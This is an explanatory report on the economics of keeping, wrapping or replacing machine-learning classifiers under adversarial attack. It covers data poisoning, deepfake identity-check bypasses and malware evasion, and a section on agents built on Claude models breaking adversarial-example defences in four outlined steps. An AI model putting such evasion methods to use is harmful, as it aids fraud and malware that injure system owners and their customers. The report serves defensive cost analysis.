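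In March 2020, the CERT Coordination Center published a general warning about adversarial examples, VU#425163. It treats them as a flaw in the standard way of training neural networks rather than in any one product, so the centre notified no vendors. According to the warning, an attacker with some information about such a model can eventually make it give whatever answer they choose. The known attacks took between seconds and weeks on ordinary computers.

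In the June 2020 version of its warning, the centre knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training together with other layers of security, and cautioned that preprocessing inputs doesn't work against an attacker who expects it. The centre made clear that almost any neural network is open to attack, but did not estimate how often attacks happen.

Poisoning may be more realistic than Raff and colleagues believed in 2023. They based their rating on the assumption that an attacker has to change a lot of data or infiltrate the labelling process. But in the antivirus experiment by Yang and colleagues, the attack worked with poisoned files making up only 0.06% of the training data. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) describe a related attack on Android malware detectors, in which the attacker adds tiny malicious-looking patterns to harmless apps so that antivirus programs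 label them as malware. Both attacks are research demonstrations, but they require only the kind of access that the person who uploaded the ransomware variants to VirusTotal had.

### Why long service may increase the risk

The longer a classifier stays in service, the more chances people have to find a way around it. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone develops a reliable attack on a classifier. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such attack is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If someone develops one in the third year and the model is frozen, the attack can keep working for the remaining seven years, whereas retraining might have stopped it within months.

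Much of the preparation for an attack is invisible to the classifier's owner. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) warns that attackers can do some of it offline, for example by training a substitute model, and that this is hard to prevent. It also notes that an attacker who obtains parts of the model in use can design harmful inputs by working directly with those parts. The longer a classifier is on sale, the more widely copies tend to spread, and attackers choose targets they can obtain. The Skylight researchers picked Cylance partly because it was easy to download, and said they had also tried to obtain a competitor's product but found it technically harder.

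An attack technique can also outlast the system it was first used on. The Chinese gang began feeding videos to face checks in 2018. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that seven years later, testers at the biometrics company iProov passed such checks in a test environment using widely available face-swapping and virtual camera software. An owner whose identity check dates from before 2018 should assume that criminals know the method.

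Age might reduce the risk in other ways. An old spam filter may have years of added rules around it, and criminals may lose interest in a product that few people still use. None of these sources compares how often people attack old and new classifiers, so we can only infer the effect of age from how attacks work.

### How AI agents change the cost

Sceptics argue that attackers choose the easiest method, which is rarely a calculated attack on the model. Raff and colleagues expect that attacking the model will eventually become the easiest method as ordinary security improves. AI agents, which can write and run code without supervision, could make this happen sooner by reducing the time that skilled people have to spend on an attack.

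*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break defences against adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues had said in 2020 that nobody could automate this kind of work. Carlini and colleagues started with more than 600,000 research papers, narrowed these down to 211 sufficiently different defences with public code, and tried to run each one. Most of the code no longer worked, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 simplified ones from a course that teaches people to attack defences.

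For each defence, the agent gets the code, a working version of the model, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change them, usually 8/255. It can also get the paper, though this didn't help in early tests. The agent has to return altered images that the defended model misclassifies. The test counts a defence as broken if its accuracy falls below half of what it was on the original images. Carlini and colleagues had their agent work in four steps:

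1. Get the defended model to run on an image.
2. Make it possible to compute useful gradients through the whole defence.
3. Try an attack with a single step.
4. Extend this to an attack with many steps, such as PGD.

An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises (75%) but only about 13% of the real defences. (The paper gives the count as both six and nine of 51, which would be 12% and 18%.) With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke fewer exercises, 13 of 24, but more real defences, 11 of 51. Tests on tidy exercises can therefore poorly predict how agents will do against real code.

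Most of the difficulty was in the programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to break 40 real defences, and on 20 of them it failed at the first step, before it had attacked anything. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the old first version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. This gap in the agents' knowledge might have reassured the owner of a legacy classifier somewhat in March 2025, but it was not a security measure.

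The models in this test are now several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. Carlini and colleagues note that in less than a year, agents had already gone from solving 4% of the problems in a well-known software engineering test to solving 55%.

Even the early attempts were cheap. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $0.51 per defence attacked, so each successful attack on a real defence cost roughly $3 to $4, including the cost of failed attempts. An attacker who can afford hundreds of attempts doesn't need a high success rate.

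The test leaves out other obstacles that a criminal would face. Its agents received the complete code of an image classifier and could run it as often as they liked. An agent attacking a bank's fraud model would also need accounts and a way around the query limits, and the altered transaction would still have to make money. Malware altered to evade detection would still have to run. Someone attacking a downloadable product would first have to work out how it functions, as the Skylight researchers did, but this is also largely work with code.

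Agents may also help attackers who don't compute gradients. The best teams in the phishing competition relied on their own expertise, and an agent that can supply some of that expertise lets less skilled people use the same approach.

An owner who has put a wrapper around a frozen model can also use an agent, giving it the full code and asking it to break the defence. If the agent succeeds, it has revealed a weakness that an attacker could find too, but a failed attempt wouldn't prove that the wrapper is secure.

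## When is it worth replacing the classifier?

Replacing a classifier with a more robust one is worthwhile when the attacks the new model stops would have cost more than the switch plus its extra mistakes on ordinary inputs. At moderate attack rates, a wrapper around the existing classifier can be cheaper, as long as attackers don't learn to get past it. Both comparisons depend on the attack rate, which few owners know.

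### The break-even point

Raff and colleagues compare the two models with a simple formula. It uses these quantities:

- A is the current model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.
- z is the accuracy that the robust model gives up.
- p is the share of all inputs that are attacks.
- cₙ is the cost of an ordinary mistake, and cₐ the cost of a successful attack.
- D is the added cost of the new model, spread over its predictions.

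If the owner keeps the current model, the average cost per prediction is

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp.

The first term covers ordinary mistakes. The second covers attacks, all of which are assumed to succeed. The robust model makes mistakes at the rate 1 − A + z on ordinary and attacked inputs alike, so it costs

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z) + D.

Replacement pays when the second sum is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

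cₐp(A − z) > cₙ(1 − p)z + D.

The left side is the attack losses avoided, and the right side is the price of avoiding them. If both kinds of mistake cost the same and D is zero, the condition becomes Ap > z. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 points of accuracy before it does more harm than good. (The paper's general break-even equation is missing a z, and its version with D has a minus sign that should be a plus. Its results for equal costs are correct.)

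Equal costs are unusual, though. A wrongly blocked newsletter costs very little, while a successful fraud may cost hundreds of dollars. For a model with 95% accuracy, a loss of 2 points and no added cost, the break-even attack rate falls quickly as attacks become more expensive:

| Cost of an attack relative to an ordinary mistake | Replacement pays if attacks exceed | Attacks per 10 million inputs |
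| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 2.1% of inputs | 210,000 |
| 10 times | 0.21% | 21,000 |
| 100 times | 0.022% | 2,150 |
| 500 times | 0.0043% | 430 |

Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building a robust model. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, which employs two of the three authors, could gain from the paper's suggestion that companies at high risk have their own staff or outside specialists assess their models. Readers can easily check the paper's algebra, but not its low estimates of p.

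### What a robust model loses and gains

For image classifiers, z is often large. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The robust models lost an average of 3.5 to 17.5 points of accuracy, depending on the dataset and on how much the attacker could change. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the average was 7.6 points. If all mistakes are equally bad, attacks would have to make up about 8% of inputs to justify that loss. The comparison is approximate because, for about half of the models, Bunzel had no published accuracy for the exact design and used that of a related one.

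The same data show that the break-even formula is too kind to robust models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of ordinary images correctly but only 75.3% of attacked ones. The formula would have it fail on 6.4% of attacks, when in fact it failed on about 25%. An owner who knows the new model's robust accuracy r can use

cₐpr > cₙ(1 − p)z + D

instead. The assumption that every attack beats the old model also favours replacement, since some attacks fail even against a weak classifier.

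Classifiers built for security may lose less. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained decision trees to detect harmful links on Twitter. They first rated how much it would cost a spammer to change each of 25 features. Dropping a few hashtags costs almost nothing, but renting more servers from hosts that ignore complaints is expensive. They then trained the trees on the assumption that attackers would change the cheap features more.

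The ordinary detector was 99.4% accurate. One robust version was 97.8% accurate and ten times as hard to evade, and another was 96.5% accurate and 10.6 times as hard, each by its own measure of difficulty. False alarms rose from 0.9% of harmless links to 2.7% and 4.1% respectively. These false alarm rates matter to an owner because 44% of the links in the test data were malicious, while nearly all links in most real traffic are harmless, so z would be close to the rise in the false alarm rate.

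### Keep, wrap or replace

Raff and colleagues' formula has only two options. An invented example shows what happens when a wrapper is the third.

A payment company's fraud model makes 10 million predictions a year with 95% accuracy. An ordinary mistake costs $1 and a successful attack costs $500. A robust replacement would cost $400,000 and be 2 percentage points less accurate. A wrapper would cost $50,000 a year and stop 60% of attacks, but it would wrongly block 0.1% of clean inputs, and each wrongful block would cost $5.

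With 1,000 attacks a year, the costs are:

| | Keep | Wrap | Replace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary mistakes | $500,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 |
| Successful attacks | $500,000 | $200,000 | $35,000 |
| Clean inputs wrongly blocked | – | $50,000 | – |
| Wrapper or new model | – | $50,000 | $400,000 |
| Total | $1.00m | $0.80m | $1.13m |

The wrapper is cheapest here. Replacement is the most expensive option even though it stops nearly all the attacks, because the new model makes 200,000 more ordinary mistakes. The ranking changes if there are more attacks, or if attackers adapt until the wrapper stops only 10% of them:

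| Attacks a year | Wrapper stops | Keep | Wrap | Replace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 60% | $1.00m | $0.80m | $1.13m |
| 1,000 | 10% | $1.00m | $1.05m | $1.13m |
| 10,000 | 60% | $5.50m | $2.60m | $1.45m |
| 10,000 | 10% | $5.50m | $5.10m | $1.45m |

If the wrapper keeps stopping 60% of attacks, it is the cheapest option when the company faces between about 330 and 3,000 attacks a year. Doing nothing is cheapest below that range, and replacing the model is cheapest above it. If the wrapper stops only 10% of attacks, it is never the cheapest option. Doing nothing is then cheapest up to about 1,300 attacks a year, and replacing the model is cheapest beyond that.

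The company therefore needs to know how well the wrapper works against attackers who expect it. JPEG compression, for example, gave far less protection once attackers knew about it. At 1,000 attacks a year, the wrapper has to stop at least 20% of them to pay for itself.

The new model's robustness matters just as much. The $1.45m figure assumes it withstands 93% of attacks. If it withstands 75%, as the best CIFAR-10 model did, replacing costs $2.35m at 10,000 attacks a year. At 70%, replacing costs the same as the wrapper.

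Charging the whole $400,000 to one year may also overstate the annual cost of replacement. If the new model lasts four years, its annual cost at 1,000 attacks a year falls to about $0.83m, only slightly more than the wrapper's. But Raff and colleagues point out that a company that retrains every quarter has to pay for robust training each time.

The company could also put the wrapper around the new model. If the wrapper stopped 60% of the attacks that fool the new model, this would cost about $1.34m at 10,000 attacks a year, the least of any option. The 60% is a generous assumption, since attacks that fool the new model may also get past the wrapper.

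### Waiting for better information

Replacement is hard to undo, since the company can't get its $400,000 back if the attacks never come. A wrapper is easier to drop, which gives the company a reason to start with one while it finds out how often it is attacked.

Suppose the company thinks there is a 90% chance that it faces 1,000 attacks a year and a 10% chance that it faces 10,000. Over two years, with the wrapper stopping 60%, the expected costs are:

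- $1.93m if it replaces the model now,
- $1.96m if it uses the wrapper for both years, and
- $1.84m if it uses the wrapper for one year, then replaces the model only if the higher figure turns out to be right.

Waiting saves about $90,000 compared with replacing at once, but only if the company can tell the two cases apart by the end of the first year. Random audits could do this, but 3,000 of them would find an average of 0.3 attacks in one case and 3 in the other, too close to tell the cases apart reliably. With 30,000 audits, the averages would be 3 and 30. At two minutes each and $50 an hour, those audits would cost $50,000, more than half of what waiting saves. Customers' fraud complaints might provide the same information more cheaply.

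Waiting is also risky, because in the bad case the company spends a year with a model that attackers can beat. If the chance of 10,000 attacks were 20% instead of 10%, replacing the model at once would be cheaper, at $2.00m compared with $2.09m for waiting.

### The risk of a hasty update

An owner who has decided to replace a model still has to choose when to install the new version. Administrators of ordinary software have the same problem with security patches. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, proposed installing a patch as soon as

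p_fail(t)·e_recover + e_patch ≤ p_breach(t)·e_breach.

The left side contains the chance that the patch is faulty, the cost of recovering from a faulty patch, and the cost of installing it. The right side contains the chance and cost of a break-in without the patch. As time t passes, the chance that the patch is faulty falls because other users discover bad patches, while the chance of a break-in rises because more attackers learn about the weakness.

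Suppose a new version of a fraud model costs $10,000 to install and $200,000 to recover from if it is faulty, and a successful attack campaign would cost $300,000. On the day of release, there is an 18% chance of a fault and a 5% chance of such a campaign, so the expected cost is $46,000 for installing and $15,000 for waiting. A month later, the chances might be 5% and 10%. Installing would then have an expected cost of $20,000, compared with $30,000 for waiting, so the owner should install it.

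The 18% comes from Beattie and colleagues, who found that vendors revised or withdrew 20 of 112 patches from 1999 to 2001. Half of the faults in those patches came to light within about 17 days, and the researchers suggested installing patches after either 10 or 30 days. These numbers are old and concern ordinary software, so they shouldn't be applied directly to classifiers.

The reasoning applies better to some classifiers than to others. A company that buys its malware detector from a vendor can wait a few weeks and see whether other customers complain about the new version. This works only because some customers don't wait, and Beattie and colleagues admit that their advice would be much less effective if everyone followed it. A bank that built its own fraud model has no other customers to learn from, so it learns nothing by delaying the new version for a month. It has to run the new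 model alongside the old one and look for new mistakes.

*When should one apply security patches?* (2002), an article on the Linux news site LWN, adds that the decision about when to patch changes if attackers are already exploiting the weakness. A reader commented that a good workaround gives administrators more time to let others test the patch. A wrapper can likewise give a classifier's operators more time before they replace it, even if it won't hold up for long.

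### How often to retrain

The owner of a fixed learner makes a smaller version of this decision again and again, since each retraining costs money and may fix some of the damage that changing attacks have done. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) proposed an algorithm that weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of using a stale model. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, developed this further. They add up the cost of mistakes and the cost of retraining over T periods, and express the second as a ratio

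α = c/(eN),

where c is the cost of one retraining, e the cost of a mistake and N the number of predictions per period. If training on one more period's data changes the error rate by at most L, the best number of retrainings is no more than

T − √(α/L).

If this limit is below 1, the owner shouldn't retrain at all. The payment company makes about 833,000 predictions a month. If retraining cost $400,000 and each mistake cost $1, α would be 0.48. With L at 0.2 points, the limit over 12 months would be 12 − √240, which is negative, so retraining would cost more than it saved. If retraining cost $20,000, the limit would be eight retrainings. The best number could be much lower than the limit. The calculation uses a single cost per mistake, so a company under attack would need to use a higher average than $1.

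A common alternative is to retrain whenever an alarm detects a change in the data. Regol and colleagues found that this works well when the cost of retraining is low but leads to far too much retraining when it is high, because the alarm is triggered without regard to cost. Their method forecasts the accuracy of the old and new models and allows for uncertainty in the forecast. It had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets and was a close second on the other.

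Alarms can also go off at the wrong time. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, ran 3,933 simulations that limited the number of retrainings. For models that stayed frozen between retrainings, a fixed schedule beat an alarm based on the error rate by 8.6 points of accuracy after a sudden change and 9.8 points after a gradual one. Random fluctuations had set off the alarm and used up most of its retrainings before the real change came. When the data switched back and forth between two states, the alarm did slightly better than the schedule, though the difference could have been chance.

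*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) tested four learning algorithms, including SVMs, on five families of Android malware. Retraining only when an alarm went off gave accuracy comparable to periodic retraining, with substantially fewer retrainings. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the periodic schedule here retrained after every 50 samples, with no limit on the number of retrainings. An alarm can save money compared with constant retraining, but an owner who can afford only five retrainings a year may do better to space them evenly.

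Neither study covers labelling, which is the hardest part of retraining for many security teams. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) calls it the main obstacle, because an expert has to take each new program apart or run it for a long time in a sandbox. Dasari assumed that the correct label arrives immediately after each prediction, which is rarely true of fraud.

If retraining takes even slightly longer than the scheduled interval, the classifier can end up being replaced half as often as planned. In Dasari's simulations, retraining was scheduled every 500 steps, but training and installing a model took 520. Since a new retraining couldn't start until the last one had finished, every second one was skipped. In the same way, an owner who plans to retrain every 12 months but needs 13 months for training and approval will get a new model only every two years.

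### Attackers who respond to the choice

The number of attacks depends partly on what the owner does, although the formulas so far hold it fixed. Suppose each attack costs a fraudster $20 to prepare and brings in $100 if it works. Against the old model, every attack earns $80. If a wrapper stops 60% of attacks, the average profit is still 0.4 × $100 − $20 = $20, so the fraudster carries on. If a new model stops 93%, the fraudster loses an average of $13 per attack and has a good reason to stop.

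The wrapper may achieve even less than this suggests. A fraudster can send two and a half times as many attacks to get the same number of successes, which returns the owner's losses to their original level. A robust model can help even if every evasion still works. If it made each attack ten times as expensive, as Chen and colleagues' Twitter detector did, the fraudster would spend $200 to earn $100.

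A successful replacement is hard to recognise afterwards. If the attackers give up, an audit will find almost no attacks. An owner who puts that low rate into the break-even formula will conclude that the old model would have been good enough, although the attackers might return if the owner went back to it.

Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, build this response into training. They treat it as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other sees the move and responds. Apart from a term that keeps the model simple, the defender chooses the model w that minimises

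Σ L(w, x) over harmless x + Σ L(w, O(w, x)) over malicious x,

where L is the loss and O(w, x) is what the attacker would send instead of x when facing model w. An owner can apply the same idea to the choice between keeping, wrapping and replacing, by estimating the attacks that each option would face instead of using last year's number for all three.

Attackers may adapt to a new classifier before its owner has seen any attack. *Trident* (2026) cites earlier research which found that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners such as VirusTotal and keep changing them until no scanner detects them. A new detector available on such a service could lose some of its advantage within weeks. Li and Vorobeychik call repeated retraining a weak answer to evasion because attackers adapt quickly, while labelling new data is slow and expensive.

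### Harm to other people

The break-even formula counts only what the owner pays. When a fraud model misses an attack, the bank may lose $500 while its customer loses savings that nobody refunds. When a face matcher accepts an impostor, the person whose identity was stolen may spend months sorting it out. Keeping a weak model can therefore be a reasonable business decision for the owner even when other people bear most of the losses.

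Suppose each successful attack on the payment company also costs customers $1,000. With 1,000 attacks a year, the total cost to the company and its customers is $2.00m if the company keeps its model, $1.20m with the wrapper and just over $1.20m with a replacement. The wrapper was clearly cheaper than replacement for the company alone, but the two cost about the same once customers' losses are included, and replacement is cheaper if the new model lasts longer than a year.

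But ordinary mistakes hurt people too. If each one costs a customer $5 in time and trouble, the replacement's 200,000 extra mistakes cost customers $1.0m, while the attacks it prevents would have cost them $0.93m. Customers as a group would be slightly worse off with the robust model than with the old one.

These gains and losses may also fall on different people. A robust model may protect some customers from fraud but wrongly block other customers' payments, and a total can't show whether that is fair. If a welfare office checks identities with a face matcher, a false rejection could leave someone without money for food. False alarms can also harm users indirectly. Berruz Chungata and colleagues note that even a fairly low rate can lead users to distrust a malware detector and ignore its warnings, including real ones.

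The decision to replace a classifier can also affect people who have no connection with its owner. If a bank makes fraud unprofitable, the fraudsters may move to a smaller bank with a weaker model. A company that updates its malware classifier late benefits because earlier customers have already found the faults, but any of its computers that are infected in the meantime can be used to attack others.

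Raff and colleagues reserve their strongest advice for three groups: organisations that offer attackers a large reward (such as banks), companies that supply models to others, and governments and their contractors. They choose these groups mainly because of the risk of attack, but these are also the cases where people outside the organisation have the most to lose. A supplier's customers bear the losses from a weak model, and citizens usually can't use a different tax office.

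Laws can make a classifier's owner bear more of the total cost of attacks. If the payment company had to refund the $1,000 that each victim loses, an attack would cost it $1,500 instead of $500. Replacing the model would then be cheaper than keeping it once attacks exceeded about 430 a year, instead of about 1,300.
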